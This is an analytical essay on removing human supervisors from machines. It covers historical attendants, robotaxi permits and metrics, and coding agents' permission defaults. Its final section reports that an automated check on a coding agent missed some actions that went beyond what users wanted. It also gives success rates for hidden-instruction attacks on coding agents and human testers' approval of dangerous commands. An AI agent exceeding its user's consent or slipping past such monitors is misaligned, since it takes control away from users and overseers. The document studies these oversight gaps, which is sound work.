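These cases don't show how many companies hide human work. The SEC looks for investors who were misled, and the FTC for consumers who lost money. When a firm's hidden workers do a good job and its investors make a profit, nobody has much reason to complain. If the firm's software later becomes good enough to replace the workers, nobody may ever discover the original lie.

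A rise or fall in prosecutions would not reveal much about the trend either, since it might only reflect what regulators chose to pursue. The 2026 indictment that Quinn Emanuel mentions, *United States v. Chidambaran*, concerns an AI automation company but alleges misleading statements about its finances, not hidden labour.

The conduct at Nate and Presto also dates from 2019 to 2023. Current models can do much of the work those companies needed people for, so a firm that wants to exaggerate its product's autonomy today probably has less reason to staff an entire call centre. It could let the agent handle most orders and have a few people quietly correct the difficult ones, which would be cheaper and much harder to detect with a stopwatch test.

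## History: lifts, telephone exchanges, ships, trains and cockpits that lost their attendants

It is easier to date when older machines lost their attendants, because anyone who stepped into a lift could see whether it had an operator, whereas Nate's customers couldn't see who was placing their orders. For each machine, the dates that matter are when it could run without the attendant, when the attendant became optional, and when the attendant left.

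| Machine and attendant | Could run without one | Attendant optional | Attendant gone | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York lifts: operator | Before 1945 | Varied by building | Mostly by 1963 | Over 18 |
| AT&T exchanges: local operator | 1889, poorly | 1919 | 1978 | 89 |
| Ships' engine rooms: engineer on watch | 1961, according to one ship's builders | 1971 (recommendation), 1984 (binding rules) | At night only | 23 to the binding rules |
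| Metros: driver | 1968, except for the doors | 1981 | Never aboard the new driverless lines | 13 to the first such line |
| United's Boeing 737s: third crew member | 1967 | 1967, but for the union | 1981 | 14 |

### Lifts

Early lifts had a dangerous gap between the car and the floor. Gizmodo, a technology news site, reports that manufacturers added safety bumpers and automatic stopping before they built lifts that needed no operator. Passengers distrusted the new lifts. Lee Gray, a historian of the lift industry, describes people who walked in, saw nobody at the controls and stepped back out to look for the operator. According to Elevator World's *The Same as It Was*, operators stayed as lifts became more automatic because they still had essential tasks and made passengers feel safe.

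In September 1945 New York's lift operators went on strike. Office lifts couldn't run without an operator, so about 1.5 million people stayed away from work, according to *Our History*, the union 32BJ SEIU's own account. On the fifth day the War Labour Board persuaded both sides to accept arbitration, the Timaru Herald reported in *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945). The strike ended after six days with a ten-year peace agreement.

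Gizmodo describes the strike as the turning point for automatic lifts. It gave building owners a good reason to want them, but New York still had 35,000 lift operators in 1950. By 1963 it had 10,000, according to a union president in a news report reposted by Realtime1960s, and he expected the job to disappear from the city within another decade. The steepest documented fall therefore began at least five years after the strike, as one would roughly expect if owners had to replace their lifts first.

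Operators had also watched over passengers, which automatic controls didn't do. In a 1953 newspaper clipping collected by Pessimists Archive, the president of a union local with 4,000 members argued that operators protected tenants from robbery and assault. Ten years later, some young women in New York refused to board an empty lift and waited until half a dozen people were inside. No police figures showed that crime had risen, but some newer buildings had television cameras, where remote monitoring replaced the operator's presence even though the lift could run without it.

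### Telephone exchanges

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator, a competitor's wife, was redirecting his calls. AT&T, which came to dominate the American network, opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, 30 years later. It replaced its last local operators in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California.

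For much of the first 30 years, the switch wasn't good enough. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) found that AT&T's early trials produced neither real savings nor better service than operators gave. The switch couldn't match operators on speed and errors until about 1917, and AT&T's engineers then began to recommend it for large cities. Measured from 1917, the lag was 61 years.

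Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the delay to how many other activities depended on the operator. Operators timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know how to reach someone. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't do on a dial with only numbers, so AT&T put letters on the dial. It also had to supply new handsets and directories, retrain its workforce and teach the public to dial. Some customers resented having to do the operator's work.

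The savings also depended on a town's size. A network of $n$ subscribers has $n(n-1)/2$ possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. Manual switching therefore became disproportionately complex in large cities, while machines saved little in small towns. AT&T had 32% of its telephones on dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and it converted many small towns only after the equipment had improved or the town had grown.

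In any one town the change could be sudden. Preparations took two or three years, but engineers needed only minutes to disconnect the switchboards and connect the machines. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses newspaper reports and census records to compare towns before and after this "cutover". The number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 50% to 80%. Those who remained handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. Because towns switched at different times, a national count of operators would have shown a slow transition.

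Counting only dismissals would have understated the loss of operator jobs. Operator turnover was as high as 40% a year, according to AT&T's internal memos. At that rate, if every operator were equally likely to leave, only about a fifth of those employed at the start of a three-year preparation would remain at the cutover. The company could therefore remove many jobs by not refilling them, and it needed temporary operators to keep the old system running until the cutover.

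### Engine rooms at night

Ships' engineers stopped standing watch in the engine room at night, but they stayed on board, where they can reach the engines quickly. According to Maritime Page's *Unmanned Machinery Spaces or UMS on Ships*, most ships equipped to do so leave the engine room unattended from 17:00 to 08:00. If something goes wrong, an alarm sounds in the duty engineer's cabin and in places such as the mess room and gym.

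The builders of the *Kinkasan Maru*, which went to sea in 1961, hailed it as the first "automated" ship. A ship designed to run with an empty engine room needed, among other things, controls on the bridge, automatic fire detection and an alarm for rising bilge water. Ship engineers therefore had remote monitoring before they left the engine room, whereas the cameras in New York's lifts were for buildings that already had no lift operators.

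Binding international requirements took effect on 1 September 1984, 23 years after the *Kinkasan Maru* sailed. The *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971), from the United Nations' shipping agency, IMO, had earlier called for alarms and controls that would keep a ship as safe, so far as was practicable, as it would be with people in the room. The U.S. Coast Guard had issued its own guidance in 1969, but its *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 6-84* (1984) called that guidance inadequate for many current ships because it dealt mainly with steam plants and had no specific advice on diesel propulsion.

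A shipowner has to keep showing that the equipment works. DNV is a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them. Its *Unattended machinery spaces* describes an annual survey for ships that hold DNV's certificate for unattended running. Under the Dutch government's *ItoRO no.17 UMS requirements*, the crew must also test the equipment every four months and keep the evidence on board. These repeated checks are better evidence than a demonstration on delivery day, though the crew's tests are reliable only if the crew reports them honestly.

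Owners may leave an engine room unattended partly because they lack the people to staff it, so an empty engine room doesn't always mean that the owner trusts the machine. The Dutch government notes that some smaller ships can't meet all the requirements for a formal certificate, but also can't staff the engine room continuously under acceptable working conditions.

### Metros that opened without drivers

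London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with automatic trains and a driver in every cab. According to Hitachi Rail, a train manufacturer, the driver's main job was to open and close the doors, which nobody could yet do safely from a distance. The driver could also override the automation in an emergency. Kobe, in Japan, opened the first driverless line in 1981, and Lille, in France, followed in 1983.

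Both cities built their lines for driverless trains from the start. These lines had no drivers to dismiss, so an observer waiting for job losses would have missed the change. The trains also ran on isolated tracks, where engineers could keep out most of what a driver would have had to look for.

Driverless metros then spread slowly at first and faster later. They took 29 years to reach 500 km of line and only eight more to reach 1,003 km, in March 2018, according to figures from UITP, the public transport industry's association, reported by BusinessDay. On average, cities added about 17 km a year in the first period and 63 km a year in the second, so a forecast based on the first period would have been far too low.

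Railway Technology reported in 2018 that no city with a driverless line had ever gone back to drivers. This is good evidence that the lines worked, but the total length of driverless lines doesn't show what share of the world's metro trains ran without drivers. "Driverless" also describes only who is on the train, so people may still be watching from a control room.

### The third seat in the cockpit

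American regulators at first required a flight engineer on some aircraft designed to fly without one. The DC-6 airliner entered service in 1947 with a cockpit for two. After a series of accidents to four-engine aircraft and a public inquiry, regulators decided in 1948 that all transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds must carry a flight engineer, citing the size and complexity of the DC-6 and the Boeing 377. The first American passenger jets, the Boeing 707 and DC-8, therefore had crews of at least three. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) notes that the military versions and those for foreign airlines left out the third position. Crew size in this case was therefore a poor guide to what the aircraft needed.

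In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a test of the crew's workload. It approved the DC-9 for a crew of two that year and the Boeing 737 two years later. But pilots had won a dispute with flight engineers over who should occupy the third seat, and the pilots' union wanted to keep the seat.

For more than a decade, the number of people in a 737's cockpit depended on which airline owned it:

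- In 1970 arbitrators gave United Airlines' 737s a crew of three for the length of the next union contract.
- In 1971 an arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines two, because it flew in fair weather and light traffic.
- In 1973 another arbitrator decided that Wien's flights were more like United's than Aloha's, and required three.
- In 1976 Frontier's pilots agreed to a crew of two. Wien's pilots went on strike in 1977 over the same change and accepted it in 1979.

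United used three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

The dispute then moved to the DC-9-80, a new model that the FAA had approved for two pilots in 1980. President Reagan appointed a task force under an agreement with the pilots' union that averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. McLucas and colleagues concluded in July 1981 that two people could fly the aircraft safely, and that safety didn't justify a third. They reached the same conclusion about the planned Boeing 757 and 767, provided the final designs passed certification.

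The union argued that a third person could look out for other aircraft, take work from the pilots at busy moments and help if one of them fell ill. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had reduced the work, and that a third person with little to do could become bored and distract the others. The task force recommended protecting crews of any size from distractions, for example by keeping passengers' problems away from the cockpit, which would also remove some of the third person's work there.

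Supporters of smaller crews could point to 1980, when two-crew aircraft made about 42% of US airlines' scheduled passenger departures and the airlines had no fatal accident in more than four million flights. One good year is weak evidence about rare accidents, and the task force warned against assuming that smaller crews had caused the improvement in safety. Boeing compared longer periods and found that two-crew jets had the better record, but a critic at Western Airlines argued that Boeing had skewed the result by its choice of which accidents to count as crew-related. The task force also found that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

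The decision applied to new designs, so it didn't remove engineers from older aircraft that had a station for them. Those jobs could last as long as airlines kept the aircraft.

### Why the second pilot is still there

Large airliners still fly with at least two pilots. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has studied leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests, and the more ambitious option of having a single pilot fly the whole route.

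EASA concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, it couldn't sufficiently demonstrate that the modest version, in which one pilot flies while the other rests, would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A pilot alone at the controls might fall ill or doze off, and would have nobody to cross-check decisions. Toilet breaks are also a problem. The resting pilot could take over in an emergency, but might be groggy from sleep. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that the agency had put the work on hold, pending better technology and more research.

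This result doesn't prove that the idea is dangerous. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further than EASA and doubts whether anyone could ever manage the new risks well enough. Its members' jobs are at stake, as American pilots' jobs were in 1981. But when an airline removes the third crew member, each pilot still has a colleague to catch mistakes, whereas removing the second leaves only the machine to catch them.

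The supporters also lack the kind of safety record that the task force had in 1981, when airlines had been flying two-crew jets for about 15 years. Airlines can't build up similar experience with one pilot on the same kind of flight because two are required. EASA's answer is to introduce the new equipment, such as monitors that detect an incapacitated or drowsy pilot, on flights that still have two pilots. If the equipment works well there, regulators will have some relevant data before anyone leaves the cockpit.

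### Which lessons carry over to agents

Working equipment came first in all five completed cases, but what happened next depended largely on who could obstruct the change. Passengers could walk out of a lift, and pilots could strike, so labour agreements came 11 to 16 years after the FAA's rule change. AT&T needed regulators to approve its prices, and shipowners needed inspectors to approve their alarms. Job losses were a late sign of the change in cockpits but an immediate one in towns that switched to dial telephones. The order could differ again for AI agents, because few of the people who review their work can stop the business as pilots could.

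These are also cases in which the change largely succeeded, so they can't show how often attempts to withdraw attendants fail.

Each of the five machines did one limited task, and engineers could list most of the ways it could go wrong. An engine room can flood, burn or lose power, and a sensor can detect each of these. But if a refund agent accepts a false story about a broken lamp, everything may look normal. An engine room left unattended at night is therefore a good model only for agents whose mistakes a program can recognise, because with other agents no alarm would wake the duty engineer.

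It also helps if a machine can stop safely. A lift or metro train can usually halt while someone comes to help, but an airliner has to keep flying, so losing its only pilot is much more serious. An agent that stops before sending a payment is like the lift, but stopping doesn't help once it has sent the money.

Safety records are more useful when the machine stays much the same. People could use a decade of 737 flights to judge how safe the next year's would be. But a company can replace the model inside its agent overnight, and the agent's past record then partly describes a different system. An agent can also take on new kinds of tasks without new equipment, whereas a lift only moves between floors. Cars are a closer comparison in this respect, because a public road presents far more situations than a lift shaft or an isolated track.

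The lags of 13 to 89 years aren't a forecast for agents, because AT&T had to rewire each exchange and building owners had to replace their lifts, while a software company can change a setting for every customer at once. Delays caused by the attendant's other duties seem more likely to recur, because they didn't depend on the change being mechanical. If the clerk who approves refunds also notices when a whole batch of lamps is faulty, the shop will need another way to spot faulty batches before it can safely do without the clerk.

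## Driverless cars: permits, disengagement counts and insurance claims

Robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, are the best-documented recent case of people removing a machine's human supervisor. Companies first tested them on public roads with an employee at the wheel. US regulators required the companies to report crashes and, in California, each time that employee took over. The largest operator is Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It had 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities by December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*.

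### Three permits

In California, a company needs three permits in turn from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The first allows testing with a safety driver, the second allows testing with nobody at the wheel, and the third allows deployment, which includes carrying paying passengers.

California revised its rules in April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for cars, and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Companies must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and the company's operations are safe. Under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, they must prove that they can pay damages after a crash and certify that their cars can't drive themselves outside the approved conditions. A second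 regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a robotaxi company may charge fares. Its requirements didn't change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

A 50,000-mile test is too short to show that a car is safe, though it would expose a very unsafe one. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) put the crash rate of human-driven Uber cars in San Francisco at 15.5 per million miles, or about 0.8 per 50,000. A robotaxi that crashed twice as often would have about a one in five chance of finishing the test without a crash. The DMV therefore has to rely heavily on the safety case, and companies submit only a description of the evidence for it unless the department asks for more.

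Regulators issue driverless permits, but a company that has one can still keep drivers in its cars. A company without a California permit may be running cars without drivers in Texas, where there are fewer restrictions.

### Counting takeovers

A disengagement happens when a self-driving car's automation switches off and the human test driver takes control. For about a decade, companies testing in California had to report their disengagements and test miles every year, and journalists often ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

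The rankings meant little, partly because companies counted different things. The rule's wording covered takeovers that followed a failure of the technology or were needed for safe operation, so each company had to judge which takeovers were needed. If a driver took over because of a double-parked van, one company might report it, while another might leave it out because a simulation showed that the car would have coped. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes, the California DMV now describes the rule more broadly, as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

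Companies also chose which roads to test on. Suppose a company's cars drive 100,000 test miles a year, and its software needs a takeover every 500 miles on city streets but only every 10,000 miles on freeways. The company would count 200 takeovers a year if it tested only on city streets and 10 if it tested only on freeways.

| Year | City miles | Freeway miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
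|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80,000 | 20,000 | 160 + 2 = 162 | 617 |
| Second | 20,000 | 80,000 | 40 + 8 = 48 | 2,083 |

The software hasn't changed, but the company can announce that its cars go more than three times as far between disengagements. Separate rates for city streets and freeways would show that nothing had improved. Conversely, a company that sent its cars to the most difficult junctions to learn from them would look worse.

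The disengagement count also gave companies a bad incentive to encourage safety drivers to wait before taking over. A driver who takes over as soon as he feels uneasy adds to the count, but if he waits, the car may correct the problem before he has to intervene. This doesn't prove that any company encouraged waiting.

California abolished disengagement reports in 2026, after the industry argued that many takeovers were discretionary and had little to do with safety. Companies must now report monthly on takeovers that respond to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. This measure, which the industry suggested, excludes routine takeovers, but companies still have to classify each one. Reports of hard braking require less judgement because they use measured thresholds, including deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

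Even a perfect disengagement count would stop being useful once the driver left, because nobody would be in the car to take over. An AI agent's intervention rate has the same defect, since it falls to zero if everyone stops watching. Companies running driverless tests must report when a car becomes immobilised instead of reporting disengagements. California will also penalise companies whose robotaxis block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

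### Tesla's monitors

A car with an empty driver's seat may still be supervised. When Tesla began robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, its employees supervised the cars as safety monitors, usually from the front passenger seat. An empty driver's seat is still harder to fake than a low disengagement rate, because anyone on the pavement can see whether a car has a driver.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced in January 2026 that the company was removing the monitors in Austin. Signs that the whole Austin fleet was running without them appeared only seven months later, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). The evidence came from Ethan McKanna, whose website, Robotaxi Tracker, compiles public data and sightings. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, also reported fleet-wide unsupervised operation only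 as a possibility. A passenger who rode without a monitor that spring could confirm only that Tesla had removed the monitor from that car.

Tesla's mileage claims need similar care. The company reported 380,000 "unsupervised" miles in late July 2026 and more than a million by 3 September, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. On 2 December it claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles, which may include supervised rides or earlier testing, as Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The total could also be entirely unsupervised, and arithmetic can't settle which. Nine million miles in 90 days is 100,000 a day, or 77 for each of the roughly 1,300 cars that Robotaxi Tracker counted by December. The fleet was smaller earlier in the period, so each car would have had to drive further, but taxis can do that.

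The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, is stronger evidence because it has no steering wheel or pedals. An employee on board might be able to stop it but couldn't drive it in the ordinary way, so Tesla can't easily put a safety driver back. Public rides began in Austin in September 2026 and in Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercabs take over Austin's F1 weekend* (2026) found 463 Cybercabs in Texas's vehicle registry in late October. Teslarati is an enthusiast site, but others can check its count against the registry.

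The Cybercab's missing controls don't show that it is safe. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into the car the day after its Austin launch, according to the Los Angeles Times (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

### People on the other end of the line

An empty robotaxi can still get help from people elsewhere. California distinguishes remote drivers, who can perform some or all of the driving, from remote assistants, who only give guidance while the car keeps continuous control. If a lorry blocks the lane, for example, the car might send a request to cross the centre line. If the assistant approves it, the car still does the steering and can brake for a cyclist. Remote drivers need a permit. The DMV proposed one for assistants too, but dropped that after companies objected.

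Remote assistants are often in the Philippines, according to SFist's *Driverless Cars Will Start Getting Tickets In California Starting July 1* (2026). During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at junctions with dead traffic lights while waiting for a person's confirmation. A company with enough assistants for an ordinary evening may have far too few when hundreds of cars request the same confirmation at once.

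Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, disclosed in November 2023 that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time and needed it every four to five miles. The two figures are compatible. At 12 miles an hour, a car takes about 22 minutes to cover four and a half miles, so help lasting about 40 seconds over that distance would take up 3% of the time.

Cruise also said it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. This is better evidence that the cars mostly drove unsupervised, because one person can't continuously watch 15 cars in city traffic. Such a car is supervised only while it waits for an assistant's answer. A bill in California's legislature, SB 1246, would limit how many vehicles one remote operator may monitor, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. If the bill passes, companies will have to employ more assistants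 as their fleets grow, even if the software improves.

### Crashes and insurance claims

Crash reports can show how well cars drive without a safety driver. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* found that self-driving cars with a safety driver had 15.7 crashes per million miles in San Francisco, almost the same as Uber's human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1, while Cruise's had 58.6 in its pilot and 63.9 after deployment, about four times Waymo's rate. Both companies had removed the safety driver, so the removal alone didn't indicate how safely their cars drove. These rates are based on only about 14 crashes for Waymo and 44 for Cruise, and the companies may have driven on different streets at different hours.

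Total crashes are a poor guide to safety when a fleet is growing. The Los Angeles Times found that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, while the company's crash rate per million miles was falling.

Comparisons with human drivers are also difficult because robotaxi companies record contacts that people would never report. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) gives the example of a pedestrian who walks into a stationary car. It cites an official estimate that the police never learn of 60% of human drivers' property-damage-only accidents. Comparing Waymo's full list with police records would therefore make Waymo look more dangerous than it is.

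Insurance claims allow a more even comparison because people file them only when they think the damage is worth claiming for. A study by employees of Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, counted third-party liability claims, which other people make against a car's driver or operator. It covered 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, and compared them with Swiss Re's records of human drivers in the same areas. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

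The 92% reduction comes from two injury claims, compared with the 26 expected from human drivers. A count of two is consistent with a true average of up to about seven, which would still be a reduction of more than 70%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the exact percentage is uncertain. The authors' employers also have a stake in the result, since Waymo wants the public to trust its cars and Swiss Re may want to insure such fleets. Outsiders can't repeat the study without the companies' claims records.

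The study also measured the whole service, including its remote assistants, so it can't show how safe the cars would be without them. It covered miles Waymo drove before offering freeway rides to the public.

### When permission is withdrawn

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. A person at the wheel would probably have known not to do this. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology.

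Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the state had withdrawn permission only for unsupervised operation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise had by then admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash, so a company's own crash reports aren't always reliable either.

Waymo lost permission to drive on California's freeways in November 2026. It had begun offering passengers freeway rides there in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and recalled 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Freeway rides resumed in July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on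 freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV's freeway restriction took effect on 11 November.

Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. If so, they would probably not have appeared in a study of insurance claims. The DMV acted on the cars' behavior without waiting for an injury.

Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Its cars still carry passengers without a driver on ordinary streets, but the company is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

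## Product defaults that no longer ask for approval, and tests of human approval

A company that sells a coding agent can stop asking users to approve the agent's actions whenever it likes by changing the product's default, the setting that applies unless somebody picks another. It doesn't need a permit, unlike a robotaxi company in California, which must get one before it can take the driver out of its cars.

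### Why a default tells more than an option

The option to run an agent without approval is weak evidence that anyone does so. Claude Code had a setting called "dangerously skip permissions" while it still asked for approval by default. Such an option is easy for the seller to add, outsiders can't see how many people use it, and anyone who switches it on has chosen the risk. Vonk (2026) had chosen automatic approval for himself in June, but he points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it.

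A seller that lets its agent act without approval by default risks its reputation on how the agent behaves for beginners and people who never open the settings. The change is hard to fake because anyone can install the product and check whether it runs without asking. But the seller can reverse the default in the next update, and outsiders don't know what share of sessions keep it.

A product default is still better evidence than a forecast, because people can forecast a change without making it. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by a technology chief at the network company Extreme Networks, cites unnamed research in which 57% of IT leaders expected to remove humans from the loop within a year.

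### How Claude Code stopped asking

In early 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve every file write and shell command, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. In March, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which an automated check decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as a research preview that developers had to enable with a command and then select. In May, auto mode reached the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, again only for customers who opted in, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.156 to v2.1.158 Major Updates* (2026).

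A Claude Code release on 1 July let the agent carry on if the user hadn't answered its question within 60 seconds, according to Alders (2026) in *Claude Code*. Later that month, another release turned this off by default and renamed the mode in which a person approves actions from "default" to "Manual", according to the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*.

The following month, Auto mode replaced Manual as the default for most individual users and small teams. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change on 7 August for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed on 14 August that it had taken effect. Users who had already set a different default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch.

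| Date in 2026 | Sessions affected, if nobody has chosen a mode | Starting mode |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | New sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans | Auto |
| 25 September | Interactive sessions on other companies' cloud platforms | Auto |
| 28 September | Interactive terminal and VS Code (code editor) sessions on every plan, including Enterprise | Auto |
| 29 September | Some scripted runs, which a program starts | Auto |
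| 16 October | Some scripted runs | Back to Manual |

Auto mode has therefore become the default for enterprise customers in Claude Code as well, about three weeks later than Anthropic had planned. Their administrators can still turn it off. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, organisations with its configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information, start in Manual unless someone chooses another mode.

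Often nobody is there to answer a prompt during a scripted run, so the October reversal doesn't mean that people went back to supervising these runs. In Manual mode, an unattended agent can't take an action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for approval some other way.

The status of auto mode in Anthropic's other apps is less clear. On 22 October Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached them. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November mention neither change, but an omission from a list of new features is weak evidence that the rollout didn't happen.

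### What the check does in a person's place

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions. If it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval. If a scripted run has no person to ask, the action doesn't happen and the agent keeps working.

Many actions skip the check. The agent can edit most files in the project folder freely because an engineer can inspect and undo those edits later. By default, the check blocks actions that are harder to undo or affect other people, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, changing a production system, or merging a pull request that no human has approved. A user can usually lift a block by stating the exact action and what makes it dangerous.

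Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. That is about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

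Apollo Research, a British AI safety start-up, later tested the check with synthetic attacks. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks were deliberately more malicious than anything Anthropic expects its agent to do unprompted, so neither figure is an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

In March Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes infrastructure. When it made auto mode the default in August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

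OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a Full Access mode and an Auto-review mode, which Anthropic compares with its own auto mode. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack both companies' agents with hidden instructions, for example on web pages. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time against Codex in Full Access and 6% in Auto-review. Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks even with permission checks off, so the test can't show how much protection auto mode's check adds. The Codex results also come from a rival, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published them.

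The names of a product's modes don't show which one is the default, so this comparison isn't evidence that Codex has made the same change. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google's coding agents also have their own approval settings, and one company's new default doesn't establish an industry-wide change. To compare the products' defaults, an observer would have to start a new session in each and record which actions trigger an approval prompt.

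### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

Anthropic supported the new default with an experiment on how well people use permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with the check's decisions on the same commands.

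| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89%. Using both would have stopped only six more commands than using the check alone. If the testers and the check made unrelated mistakes, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed. They caught fewer, presumably because some dangerous commands are hard for both people and models to recognise.

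Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session rather than the same people over time.

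The setting limits what the experiment can show about working developers. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command. A developer with a week of unsaved work might read more carefully. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may also take more care than usual. Anthropic conducted the experiment, and it sells the agent and benefits if customers leave it running for longer.

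Judging the check also requires knowing how often it wrongly blocks actions, because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In its March tests, Anthropic found that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for its own employees. At that rate, a developer whose agent takes 250 such actions a day would see about one wrong block a day, which seems tolerable.

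These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate for any particular workplace, but I still don't think the permission prompt is a reliable safeguard. Even if working developers caught dangerous commands at four times the testers' rate, they would miss nearly half of them.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own modes, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also leave out sessions that weren't flagged. If the systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, such harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode overall.

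### Approving commands and rejecting plans

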